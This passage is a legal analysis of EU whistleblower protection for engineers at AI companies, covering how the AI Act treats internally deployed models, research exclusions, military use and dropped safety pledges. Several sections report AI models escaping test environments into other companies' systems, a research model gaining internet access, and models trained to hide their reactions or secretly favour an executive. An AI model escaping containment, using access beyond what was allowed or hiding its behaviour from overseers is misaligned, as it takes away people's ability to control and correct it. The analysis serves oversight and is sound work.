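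These policies can cover a report that the law does not. The index gives Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI full marks for protecting people who report violations of the company's own safety framework. An engineer could report such a violation internally under the policy even if it breached no duty in the AI Act. However, AIWI warns that internal policies create no legal rights unless they expressly say so, and that standard American employment contracts usually preserve the employer's discretion.

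A good policy also does not guarantee good treatment. Meta's score more than doubled between the two assessments, but the Future of Life Institute believes the company undermines its policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Under an emergency arbitration ruling, former director Sarah Wynn-Williams faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaches an order not to promote her memoir or disparage the company.

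## Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a new model themselves before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before its release, as Matteo Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), a memorandum for Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour. A company may also keep a model for internal use permanently. Both practices are forms of internal deployment.

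Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why using a model only inside the company can be riskier than releasing it publicly. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An in-house model may also be able to read the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which no customer's chatbot could do. A public model draws complaints and scrutiny from journalists and independent testers, while a regulator may not know that an internal model exists.

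Companies increasingly use these models for AI research. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, who said AI wrote about 90% of the company's code, and OpenAI's goal of having a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Some researchers fear that models which design and train their successors could improve too fast for people to understand or control them. An engineer with evidence of this danger may be one of very few people who could warn the AI Office, but Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the Directive protects reports about risks that arise only from internal deployment.

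### Before release and without any release

What a company must do before it releases a model is a separate question from whether the AI Act covers a model it never releases. The engineer is in a much better position if a release is planned.

Suppose a company finishes pre-training a model with systemic risk in January 2027, gives it to 2,000 employees in March and plans to sell it in the Union in September. Article 55(1)(b) already covers risks that stem from development, and the Commission treats the lifecycle as starting with pre-training. Measure 4.2 of the Code is more explicit and applies its test of acceptable risk to developing and using a model as well as releasing it. An engineer who learns in April that nobody has assessed the risks can therefore report a probable breach.

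The employer might reply that it has no duties for the model until September, because under recital 97 the duties on models apply "once" a model is on the market. This is hard to reconcile with Article 52, which can require the company to notify the Commission before training has begun. If a court nevertheless agreed with the employer, the engineer could still have reported a potential breach, provided the company was very likely to release the model without the assessment. The engineer's argument would be weak if the company had booked the assessment for July.

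If the company decides never to sell the model, because it is worth more as a private research tool, there is no release to trigger the duties. The engineer then has to show that internal use alone brings the model within the Act.

If a company sells a restricted version of a model and keeps a more powerful version from the same pre-training run for its researchers, the Commission would regard both as one model that is already on the market, so Article 55 covers the private version too. The difficult case is a model from a new pre-training run that stays entirely inside the company.

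### Pistillo's argument

Pistillo argues that the Act covers most such models. His main argument has three steps:

1. **The company builds the model into a system.** A model needs other software to receive tasks and use tools. For example, Google DeepMind built its Gemini models into AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that made the company's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient.
2. **The company puts the system into service.** Under Article 3(11), this includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". Giving an internal coding agent to staff in Dublin would qualify, even though nobody pays for it.
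3. **The model then counts as placed on the market.** Recital 97 covers a provider that integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. The model "should be considered to be placed on the market", so the duties on models apply.

The strongest claim is that companies build their models into systems. There are exceptions, such as when a researcher studies a model's raw outputs, but a model that does real work for the company almost always needs tools and permissions. The claim that companies put these systems into service is also strong for staff in the Union, because the Act expressly mentions own use and its definition of an AI system does not distinguish between internal and external systems.

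The step from the system to the model is the most doubtful, but the engineer needs it because the four safety duties in Article 55 all apply to the model. If the Act covered only the system, it would impose hardly any safety duties on an internal coding agent, which is neither a prohibited practice nor one of the high-risk uses in Annex III.

Pistillo also considers a shorter argument, that "placing on the market" itself includes in-house business use. Article 3(10) refers to supplying a model for "distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity, and the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. However, he admits that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

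### Whether a recital can bring the model in

Employers' best argument that the Act does not cover models used only internally is based on Article 2(1)(a). It applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, including for their own use, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. An employer can argue that the legislature left out own use of models deliberately and that a recital cannot reverse that choice.

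The Court of Justice's case law supports the employer. In *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989), it held that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself be one. Pistillo quotes the first half of the Court's sentence to support his use of recital 97. Elsewhere he rejects a reading of recital 109 that would widen the Act's research exemption, citing later judgments that a recital cannot override an article. An employer could cite the same judgments against his use of recital 97.

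The engineer can answer that recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means, which is what recitals are for, whereas recital 109 would remove a condition that Article 2(6) plainly states. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on the definition being open enough to include the company's own use, and in ordinary language a company that lets its own staff use a tool has not supplied anything to a market.

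Under an exception in Recital 97, the duties on models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A model that only summarises the minutes of staff meetings would probably be exempt. But the exception also supports the engineer's case, because it would be pointless if internal use never triggered the duties. Pistillo notes that the Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. The Commission presumably means processes that the recital does not exempt.

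Much would then depend on whether AI research is "essential" for providing a product. Suppose a company's private model writes most of the training code for the model it will sell next year. The engineer can argue that the product could not exist in its planned form without the private model, while the company can argue that the private model was not essential because its human programmers could have written the code more slowly. The company's argument becomes less convincing as it relies more heavily on the model and employs fewer people who could replace it.

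The next sentence of the recital also helps the engineer. It provides that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the serious harm they could do. Since this directly follows the exception for internal processes, it is naturally read as excluding these models from the exception. An employer could reply that "relevant" refers only to duties that already apply, and that this sentence, too, is only part of a recital.

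Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before it is placed on the market. Read literally, this exclusion fits a private research agent very well. Recital 97 would limit it to models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities, but the article does not contain that limit. Because the exclusion ends when the model is placed on the market, it makes the employer's case considerably stronger unless building the model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market.

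Pistillo adds that under a narrow reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. This is a good argument about the Act's purpose. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume that what stays in-house is out of scope. A court could still decide either way, since the wording of Article 2(1)(a) favours the employer while the recital, the guidelines and the Act's purpose favour the engineer. It would therefore be risky for the Commission to impose a large fine based on the broader reading. But a whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is within scope, and an argument this well supported should provide them.

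### The exclusions for research and testing

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes a model or system if scientific research and development was the "sole purpose" for which a company "specifically developed" it and put it into service. A company might argue that its research agent fits this description exactly.

Pistillo reads the research exclusion narrowly. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once the company puts the resulting system into service. To find the boundary, he looks to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would be exempt, but a system that a company uses to make its training runs more efficient would not.

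The comparison with chemicals is not very convincing. Pistillo himself points out that the Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and that under the General Data Protection Regulation, which is more similar to the AI Act, scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. A court could easily conclude that a laboratory's AI research is scientific.

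The words "specifically" and "sole" provide a better argument against the company. A general-purpose model can by definition perform many tasks, so the company would have difficulty claiming that it developed one for science alone. The claim fails if staff also use the model to write advertising copy or fix customers' software.

A company could avoid this by building a separate research agent around its general-purpose model and using that agent only for scientific experiments. Pistillo leaves open whether it is enough for the system to meet the conditions when the model inside it does not. If it is enough, the Act does not cover the system, and the system probably cannot bring the model under the Act through recital 97.

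Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a system into service or places a model or system on the market. This exclusion concerns work on the model itself, while Article 2(6) concerns work done with the model. Pistillo reads the Article 2(8) exclusion as ending when internal deployment begins. A company can rely on it while training a model or testing it in isolation, but once 500 programmers use the model every day, the company can no longer describe all of that use as testing.

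There may be no clear date when testing ended and use began. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can pass gradually from experiments to work the company relies on. An engineer who wants to show that testing has ended can look for practical signs, such as a launch announcement to staff, a support team, or deadlines the company could not meet without the model.

### Use outside the Union

Most developers of the strongest models are American, and they may use an internal model only in the United States. Under Article 3(11), "own use" must take place in the Union, and Pistillo accepts that this condition is unclear. Suppose a Californian company gives a research agent to 3,000 employees, 40 of whom work in Dublin. Those 40 probably use it in the Union, even if the servers are in Texas, and the Act sets no minimum number of users. If the company blocks access from Dublin, it has not put the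 system into service in the Union, and Pistillo's main argument fails.

He suggests another route, Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers and deployers outside the Union if someone uses their system's output in the Union. For example, the Californian agent might design a new training method that colleagues in Dublin then apply. But Article 2(1)(c) mentions only AI systems, and recital 97 does not treat a model as placed on the market merely because its output reaches the Union. The company would probably come within the Act as a system provider with few duties, without Article 55 applying to the model.

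A company may therefore be able to keep a private model outside the Act by denying its European staff access. This is not necessarily an abuse under the Directive's purpose limb, since companies may choose not to operate in the Union, just as they may choose to stay below a compute threshold. The engineer would have a better case if the company announced a block but let people in Dublin keep using the agent through their American colleagues' accounts.

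### What the AI Office would know about an internal model

Kwon and Casper compared the Act and the Code with state laws in California and New York and a US federal bill. They found three gaps in how these frameworks handle internal deployment: uncertain scope, assessments that do not keep up with changing systems, and regulators' lack of information. They reach the same conclusion as Pistillo about the AI Act's scope by much the same reasoning, so their paper adds little independent support for it.

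Their criticism of the Code's assessments is more useful. Signatories must update their Model Reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it has gained new tools or more computing power, but the company decides what is material. Suppose an internal agent gets permission to edit code in February, start small training runs in March and start large ones in April. Managers might call each change minor and never reassess the risks. An engineer who has recorded each change and its date can show that the April agent is very different from the one the company assessed.

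Kwon and Casper also warn that a company that sets its own risk tiers could describe its offices as a lower-risk environment that needs weaker safeguards. That might be justified if the concern is misuse by strangers, but it is much less convincing if the concern is that the model will act against its operators' instructions, because the model has more permissions inside the company.

According to Kwon and Casper, the AI Office will learn little about a model used only internally, because the detailed Model Report is due only when a signatory places a model on the market. The Office would mainly have the company's Framework, which describes procedures in general terms, and any reports of serious incidents. This is hard to reconcile with their own reading of recital 97, because if internal deployment counts as placing a model on the market, the Model Report should be due then too. An engineer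 whose company has deployed a model internally without a report could argue this, though the company may have read the Code in good faith as Kwon and Casper do.

Without a report, the AI Office is unlikely to find a model used only inside the company. It can demand documents, but it needs to know what to ask for. A report that gives the model's internal name, the date staff began using it and its permissions would let the Office ask precise questions, even if it is still unsure whether Article 55 applies.

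### The July incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Other developers have had similar incidents. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI over the July incident and Anthropic over a separate one. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the fullest account of the legal position, which an unnamed Commission official gave to Euronews. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The incident had also affected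 customers in the Union.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. He is right about the escape, because the company has not supplied the escaped agent to anyone for its intended purpose. But his claim about development and testing goes too far, because Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from development, at least for models on the market or on their way to it.

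The official's theory also has a weakness. No scope provision in the Act applies the duties on models simply because a model has affected the Union. The closest wording, "impact on the Union market", comes from the definition of systemic risk, which describes the risks a provider must assess but does not determine who is a provider. The Commission might also rely on the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exclusion for testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and an accidental break-in hardly fits that definition.

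Euronews reported that the incident happened before the models were on the EU market, although Stan describes one of them as OpenAI's flagship. If either model came from the same pre-training run as a version OpenAI already sold in the Union, the Commission would treat the two as one model, and Article 55 could apply without any argument about escapes. This would not help if the first version was on the market before August 2025, because OpenAI would then have until August 2027 to comply. Someone on the training team would probably know which situation applied.

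An insider could have relied on three duties.

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider the July incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. They note that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office and the public, so an insider could not have accused the company of hiding the whole event. But according to Euronews, the AI Office found OpenAI's voluntary documents insufficient and sent a formal request for information. If those documents had left out an earlier escape, for instance, an employee who knew about it would have had something important to report.

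**Security.** The Commission seems to read the duty of adequate cybersecurity in Article 55(1)(d) as covering containment of the model, although the wording suggests only protection against intruders. Recital 115 gives the wider reading some support, since it also mentions the circumvention of safety measures. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests for information dealt with security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). An engineer who had warned managers about a hole in the test environment could therefore cite this duty.

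**Assessing and mitigating systemic risks.** Testing how well a model can hack is a sensible part of risk assessment, but it is dangerous if the test environment is weak. If managers knew the environment was weak and ran the test anyway, an engineer could report a failure to mitigate a risk that arose during development.

Reasonable grounds should be enough for all three, despite the doubt about scope. An engineer who reports now can point to the official's statement, the formal requests and the article by Bastians and Herbosch. One who reported in August had less to rely on, but could cite the wording of Article 55 and the Commission's guidelines on the model lifecycle. If the company produced a memo in which its lawyers told staff that the Act did not apply to testing, the engineer's belief would be harder to defend but not unreasonable, because the Commission disagrees with such a broad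 view.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, OpenAI had not filed an official report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. An engineer therefore can't assume that the company has filed a report just because it is talking to the AI Office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for such reports and made clear that filing one does not admit wrongdoing, which may reassure managers who fear that a report would be a confession.

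The European Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control, how well people can monitor them, and AI that improves itself. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the experts raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported. If they are right, employees are the most likely to reveal these incidents.

### OpenAI's pause in September

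OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, it described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Commission does not appear to have commented publicly on it.

This event gives an insider much weaker grounds for a report than the July incident. Pausing was a way to reduce the risk, so it was not a breach. The limited internet access was probably not a serious incident either, if the model damaged nothing and no copy of its parameters left the company. If a copy left, that would be a serious cybersecurity breach under the Commission's guidelines, and the Code's five-day limit would apply.

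An insider would have a stronger case with evidence of what happened before the pause. Suppose an engineer told managers in August that the research environment was not properly isolated, and the managers continued training without fixing it. After the July incident, the company could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger. The engineer could report a failure to mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55(1)(b), and perhaps inadequate security under Article 55(1)(d).

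The scope of the Act is a greater obstacle here. Pistillo's argument applies only once a company deploys a model internally, and he accepts that the Act doesn't cover at least some of the earlier training and testing. The Commission official's theory would help only if the research model affected the EU market. The engineer would therefore need to show that OpenAI planned to release the model, that it was another version of a model already on sale, or that staff in the Union were already using it for ordinary work.

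If the company planned to release the model, the engineer would have reasonable grounds to believe that the Act applied, given the Commission's view of the lifecycle. An engineer who did not know the company's plans could probably also rely on that view, since developers normally train their most capable models to sell them or build on them. But an engineer who knew that the model was an experiment, and that nobody would ever release it or use it for other work, would have to argue that the Act covers the kind of activity that Article 2(8) excludes. A court might well find that belief unreasonable, especially if the engineer had read the article.

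An engineer in California would have a stronger legal basis for reporting under state law. Kwon and Casper explain that SB 53 expressly requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send the state confidential quarterly summaries of those assessments. The law does not define when internal use becomes "extensive", and the state cannot independently verify the summaries. But an engineer who reports a danger from internal use does not first have to prove that the model counts as being on the market.

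## Safety concerns that match no AI Act duty

It is unclear how far the AI Act's duties apply to internal models, and for some other safety concerns the Act may contain no matching duty at all. The table sorts concerns that an engineer at an AI company might have. "Covered" means that a duty clearly applies. "Arguable" means that the engineer could have reasonable grounds to believe that one applies. "Outside" means that the engineer would probably have to rely on some other law.

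| Concern | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractors can copy the weights of a model with systemic risk | Covered | Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate security |
| The company skips necessary safety tests before release | Covered | Article 55(1)(a) requires evaluation |
| The company conceals a death that its model caused | Covered | Article 55(1)(c) requires a report |
| Safeguards seem too weak, though the company has tested them fully | Arguable | Article 55(1)(b) requires mitigation but sets no level |
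| A model used only inside the company is dangerous | Arguable | Internal use may not count as placing on the market |
| A model below the compute threshold matches the most advanced ones | Arguable | Article 51 fits its capabilities, but the Commission normally waits until it has designated the model |
| A weaker or specialised model is dangerous | Outside | Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk |
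| A dangerous model is on offer only outside the Union | Outside | Article 2(1)(a) requires placing on the Union market |
| A weapon system built only for armed forces is unreliable | Outside | Article 2(3) excludes it |
| A general-purpose model sold only to defence ministries is unsafe | Arguable | The military exclusion in Article 2(3) names systems, not models |
| The company openly drops a public safety pledge | Outside | No provision obliges a company to keep a voluntary pledge |
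| The company plans to automate AI research quickly | Outside | No provision limits the pace of research |
| A model secretly favours the company's chief executive | Arguable | The hidden loyalty may be a source of systemic risk |
| A few executives control a very powerful model | Outside | The Act does not regulate who runs a company |
| The company treats its models cruelly | Outside | The Act creates no duties towards models |
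| Competition makes the whole industry move too fast | Outside | Each provider answers only for its own models |

### Dangerous models that escape classification

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and its own tests show that the model helps novices make a virus more infectious. The Commission has not designated the model. An engineer who reports the result can rely on the wording of Article 51 if the model matches the most advanced models. If it is clearly weaker, Article 55 does not apply, even though the model can help with a weapon, because Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. That comparison also changes over time, so a capability that was exceptional in 2025 may be ordinary by 2027 while remaining just as dangerous.

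A specialised model of any size can fall outside the duties. For example, a biotechnology firm might train a model only on genetic sequences and find that it can design viruses that evade existing vaccines. The model could not write a letter or a computer program, so it would lack the "significant generality" that Article 3(63) requires of a general-purpose model. Articles 53 and 55 would not apply to it, and the Commission could not designate it, because only general-purpose models can be designated. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, has no entry for biological design either.

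The engineer should still check the prohibitions in Article 5, which apply to AI systems regardless of their training compute. None of them mentions weapons, but one covers systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A small companion chatbot that encourages lonely teenagers to stop eating might fall under it.

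### Models kept out of the Union

If a Californian company sells access to its model only to American customers and blocks everyone in Europe, it has not placed the model on the Union market, so Article 55 does not apply, even if some of the engineers who built it work in Dublin. The risk that a terrorist in California could use the model to plan an attack on Paris does not change this, because the Act's scope depends on where the company offers the model, not where the harm occurs.

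An American customer may build the model into an app and sell the app in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the developer has clearly excluded the Union, the customer becomes the provider of the model. The safety duties then apply, but to a company that may know very little about how the model works. An engineer at the developer who learns through work that the customer has ignored these duties could report the customer.

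The engineer should also check whether the block actually keeps EU customers out. If the company's sales team tells a Berlin customer to sign up through its New York office, the company is probably supplying the Union market. A European launch scheduled for next month would also change the result, because the engineer could then report a breach that is very likely to occur.

### Military and national security use

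Article 2(3) of the AI Act contains three exclusions, which remain in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). First, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of Union law and does not affect the Member States' powers over national security. Second, it does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Third, it does not apply to AI systems that are not on the market or in service in the Union, but whose output someone in the Union uses exclusively for those purposes. The last two exclusions apply to private contractors as well as armies.

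Suppose an engineer at a drone company discovers that its targeting software mistakes ambulances for military trucks. If the company sells the software only to armed forces, the engineer has no breach of the AI Act to report, even if the fault could kill people. If the company also sells the software to a civilian rescue service, the Act applies to the civilian product because the software's purpose is no longer exclusively military.

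An army may also use a product that a company made for civilians. The words "in so far" in Article 2(3) limit the Act's military exclusion to the military use, so the company keeps its duties towards everyone else, even though recital 24, read literally, could exempt the whole product. The recital, in the copy published by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, states that a civilian system used for military purposes should not fall within the Act.

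The second and third exclusions mention only AI systems. The legislature mentioned models explicitly when it wanted to exclude them, as in Article 2(6) on scientific research. A company that trains a general-purpose model with systemic risk and sells it only to defence ministries may therefore have to comply with Article 55. The company would argue that the Act cannot affect national security powers. This argument is strong if an intelligence service commissioned the model, but weaker if the company developed it on its own initiative and offered it to several armies. An engineer could reasonably believe that the duties apply in the second case, although the Directive's limits on classified information would restrict what the engineer could disclose.

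The boundary of national security is uncertain. According to an article on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog, the exclusion conflicts with the case law of the Court of Justice, and national security is difficult to separate from public security. In *Privacy International* (2020), for example, the Court held that EU privacy law still applied when a state made telecommunications companies pass data to its security agencies. An intelligence service and the police could both use the same software to search crowds for a terrorist, and ordinary policing falls within the Act. An engineer who knows that the police use the software has a much better case than one who knows only that an intelligence service does.

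### A safety pledge that the company drops

Anthropic's public safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, as The Next Web noted in November in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

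An Anthropic engineer might think that withdrawing the pledge made a disaster more likely, but the Act did not require the pledge and does not prevent a company from withdrawing one. Article 55 applied to Anthropic in the same way before and after the change. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic must record why it changes the Framework it gives the AI Office. An engineer could therefore report a missing or false explanation, but not the change of policy itself.

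*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same gap in American law, where a company may create an obvious risk by releasing a model without following its own safety policy and still break no law. The gap is narrower in Europe, because a signatory that ignores its Framework has probably failed to mitigate a risk as Article 55 requires. But it remains for promises a company makes elsewhere, such as in a speech or on its website.

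If a company secretly abandons a pledge but keeps advertising it, an engineer could report this as a breach of consumer law, which the Whistleblower Directive has covered from the start. Article 6 of the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits companies from misleading consumers about "the extent of the trader's commitments". If managers abandon a pledge in March but advertise it until June, they may mislead people who chose the company's chatbot because of it. Once the company announces the change, this argument applies only to the months before the announcement.

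Many safety goals are too tentative even for this argument. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 19 February 2026 the company set a goal of having, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic expressed only "moderate confidence" in reaching the goal, and missing the date would not have broken a promise or a law. It completed the goal in October.

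The same applies to voluntary safety measures. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 30 November 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. If a company ended such a pause early, that alone would not be enough, and an engineer would need to show that the model it then released breached Article 55.

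### Fast research and an industry-wide race

AI companies set public targets for automating their own research, such as OpenAI's aim, mentioned by Kwon and Casper, of having an automated research "intern" by September 2026. An engineer may fear that such a programme will produce models faster than anyone can check them. But no article of the Act sets a maximum pace, and Article 2(8) excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, so a plan to automate research quickly is not a breach.

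The engineer has a better argument once a particular model is automating AI research. The Code of Practice lists this ability among the capabilities that can be a source of systemic risk. If a signatory sells such a model without ever having considered this ability, the engineer can report an inadequate risk assessment. If the company never releases the model, the engineer must first overcome the doubts about whether the Act covers internal deployment. In either case, the report should concern what the company failed to assess, not how ambitious its timetable is.

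The danger may also come from the industry as a whole. Suppose five companies each test new models for six weeks, then five, then four, because none of them wants to release last. Each company's tests might still satisfy Article 55. An engineer might object to this race, but the Act gives each provider duties only for its own models and doesn't require anyone to slow the others down.

Some leaders of these companies share the concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. In its October 2026 roadmap, his company, Anthropic, treats the speed of research as a policy question separate from the safeguards on individual models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework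 by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The AI Act deals almost entirely with such safeguards.

The Directive could even apply to an attempt to stop the race, because it covers breaches of EU competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit output or technical development. If the five companies secretly agreed to delay their next models, an engineer might be able to report the agreement. The companies could argue that its safety benefits justify it, but they would have to prove this.

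### Control over a powerful model

A model that obeys its operators perfectly can still be dangerous if they want to seize political or economic power. The Code's definition of loss of control does not cover this case because it describes a model that people can no longer direct.

Suppose an engineer finds training examples that teach a model to put the chief executive's secret instructions ahead of its users' interests. The Code mentions concentration of power among the risks that signatories may need to consider, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole". If the company plans to sell the model to ministries and newspapers, the secret instructions could affect many institutions at once. The engineer would have reasonable grounds to report a failure to assess and mitigate this risk. The company may also be committing a simpler breach of Article 53, which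 requires the documentation for companies that build on the model to give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations.

Ordinary concentration of control is much harder to report. A board may be unwise to give two executives sole authority over the company's strongest model, but the Act does not determine how a company divides authority among its managers. If the company uses the model to drive competitors out of the market unlawfully, the engineer can report a breach of competition law, but becoming very rich and influential by selling a better product is not a breach.

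### The treatment of the models themselves

Some people think advanced AI models might be able to suffer. An engineer who believes this might object to experiments that appear to distress a model, or to deleting an old one.

The AI Act creates no duties towards models. Article 1 protects health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment, and the definition of a serious incident lists harm to people, infrastructure, property and the environment. The Code includes "non-human welfare" among the risks that signatories may need to consider. An engineer could argue that the phrase includes AI, but it more naturally refers to animals, and the Code covers only harm that models might cause, so it does not cover harm that people might do to them.

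The facts may still support a report about safety. For example, an experiment that teaches a model to hide its reactions from its developers could make later safety tests less reliable. The engineer can report that the company has ignored this risk without proving that the model feels anything.

### Whether it is enough to protect reports of breaches

The EU legislature deliberately limited the Directive to breaches. Under recital 5, the Directive's common standards are meant for areas where enforcement needs strengthening, a lack of reports from insiders weakens enforcement, and breaches can seriously harm the public interest. On this view, the law protects whistleblowers because they help authorities enforce rules, and a warning about lawful conduct gives authorities no breach to act on.

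Supporters of this approach can say that the AI Act leaves out few serious dangers. The duty to mitigate systemic risks is open enough to cover new ones, and the Directive's definition of a breach includes getting round the rules in ways that defeat their purpose. Koivula and Koch stress that reporters stay protected even if an investigation finds no violation. But their guide explains the law without defending its limits, and Koch has since argued for wider protection in the United States.

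Legal certainty is another reason to limit protection to reports of breaches. An AI company holds information that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and it needs to know when its staff may disclose it. The AI Office needs a way to decide which reports to investigate first. There is also a democratic argument that elected legislators should decide which risks a company may take, and that an engineer who disagrees with them should not gain special protection for disclosing confidential documents.

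The main objection is that new dangers appear before the rules about them. Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for American legislators, that nobody can report a violation when there is no law to violate. AIWI adds that the exact form of frontier AI risks may be hard to predict. The Act's history supports this objection. Its duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT was released. For most of that time, an engineer who saw a company ignore a dangerous capability had no AI Act duty to cite.

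The open duty already exists and will apply to new dangers from models with systemic risk on the Union market as soon as they appear, which a supporter of the present law could fairly cite in its defence. But the duty does not cover the virus-designing model, the ambulance-targeting drone or the race between companies.

Ganz and Koch also cite figures from other industries, where whistleblowers revealed 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. This shows that insiders notice things formal checks miss. But fraud is already illegal, so the figures do not show whether protecting people who warn about lawful dangers would work equally well.

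The other objection is that insiders cannot judge whether the law covers their concern. NEIWA, whose members handle whistleblowers' reports, told the Commission that people are often unsure of the Directive's scope and that this discourages or delays reports. To judge this, an AI engineer has to understand the Directive, the AI Act, a national statute and perhaps the Code of Practice, while the employer can ask its lawyers.

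The Directive and expert advice only partly help engineers who are unsure whether a safety concern is a legal breach. The Directive protects reasonable mistakes about the law, which helps people who report but not those who stay silent because they conclude that their concern is probably outside the law. Engineers can also get advice before they identify themselves. AIWI says the AI Office's channel lets insiders have experts evaluate a concern anonymously, and its own Third Opinion service lets them question independent experts without revealing confidential information. Technical experts can tell an engineer that a model is dangerous, but the engineer also needs to know whether a court would find a breach.

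A test based on danger would also be uncertain, because people disagree about how likely and how serious a danger must be. One solution is to set a numerical threshold. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It also requires the harm to arise in one of several listed ways. Ganz and Koch would accept the threshold as a minimum but remove the list, so that the law also covers dangers nobody has foreseen.

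The objectors have the stronger argument. The Directive's present limits give employers some certainty but engineers very little, because several rows of the table depend on arguments that no court has decided. Several European countries have protected warnings about danger for years. Their experience suggests that a wider rule can work, although it would need to exclude differences of opinion about company strategy.

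### What the European Convention on Human Rights can add

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression and can help a whistleblower even if nobody has broken the law. The leading case is *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC. In 2012 he gave a journalist sixteen documents, most of them tax returns, which showed how multinational companies lawfully reduced their taxes in Luxembourg. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The Grand Chamber, the most senior formation of the European Court of Human Rights, held by twelve votes to five that this violated Article 10.

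The Court applied the six factors from *Guja v Moldova*, which amount to these questions:

- Did the person have another effective way to report?
- Was the information authentic?
- Did the person act in good faith?
- How strong was the public interest in the information?
- How much damage did the disclosure do?
- How severe was the penalty?

In *Halet*, the Court said that information can be of public interest if it reveals unlawful conduct, conduct that is legal but reprehensible, or a matter that causes legitimate public debate. The weight of the public interest generally decreases in that order. The Court also accepted that when an employer's normal practices are lawful, going to the media may be the only effective option, because an authority would have no violation to stop.

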